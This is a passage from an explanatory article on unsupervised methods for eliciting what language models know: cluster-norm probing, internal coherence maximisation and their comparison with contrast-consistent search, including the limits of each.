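*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distractions like the random words by normalising clusters of similar activity separately. If the banana prompts form one cluster and the shed prompts another, subtracting each cluster's average removes much of the difference between them. The most prominent pattern left over may still not represent truth.

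Newer methods change the requirement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximisation, which checks the answers to different questions against one another. A language model first labels every example, and a repair step removes logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct. The procedure then divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the others, uses the trained model to relabel the group, and repairs any new contradictions. It repeats this for several rounds. The final labels should avoid contradictions and be predictable from one another.

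A labelling based on the number of letters in each question would probably fail this test, because a model would struggle to learn the rule from examples, but one based on "Banana" and "Shed" would be easy to predict. The main protection against such a labelling is the model's first set of labels, which reflects what it learned from human writing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) therefore calls the full process semi-supervised, although the coherence step uses no labels.

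The same paper reports that internal coherence maximisation and several related methods have matched models trained on correct answers. That is a large improvement on contrast-consistent search, whose probes fell more than 12 percentage points short of probes trained on the correct answers. But researchers could confirm the match only on questions whose answers they already knew. If a model's training text repeats a misconception in many forms, labels that follow the misconception may be as coherent as the true ones.
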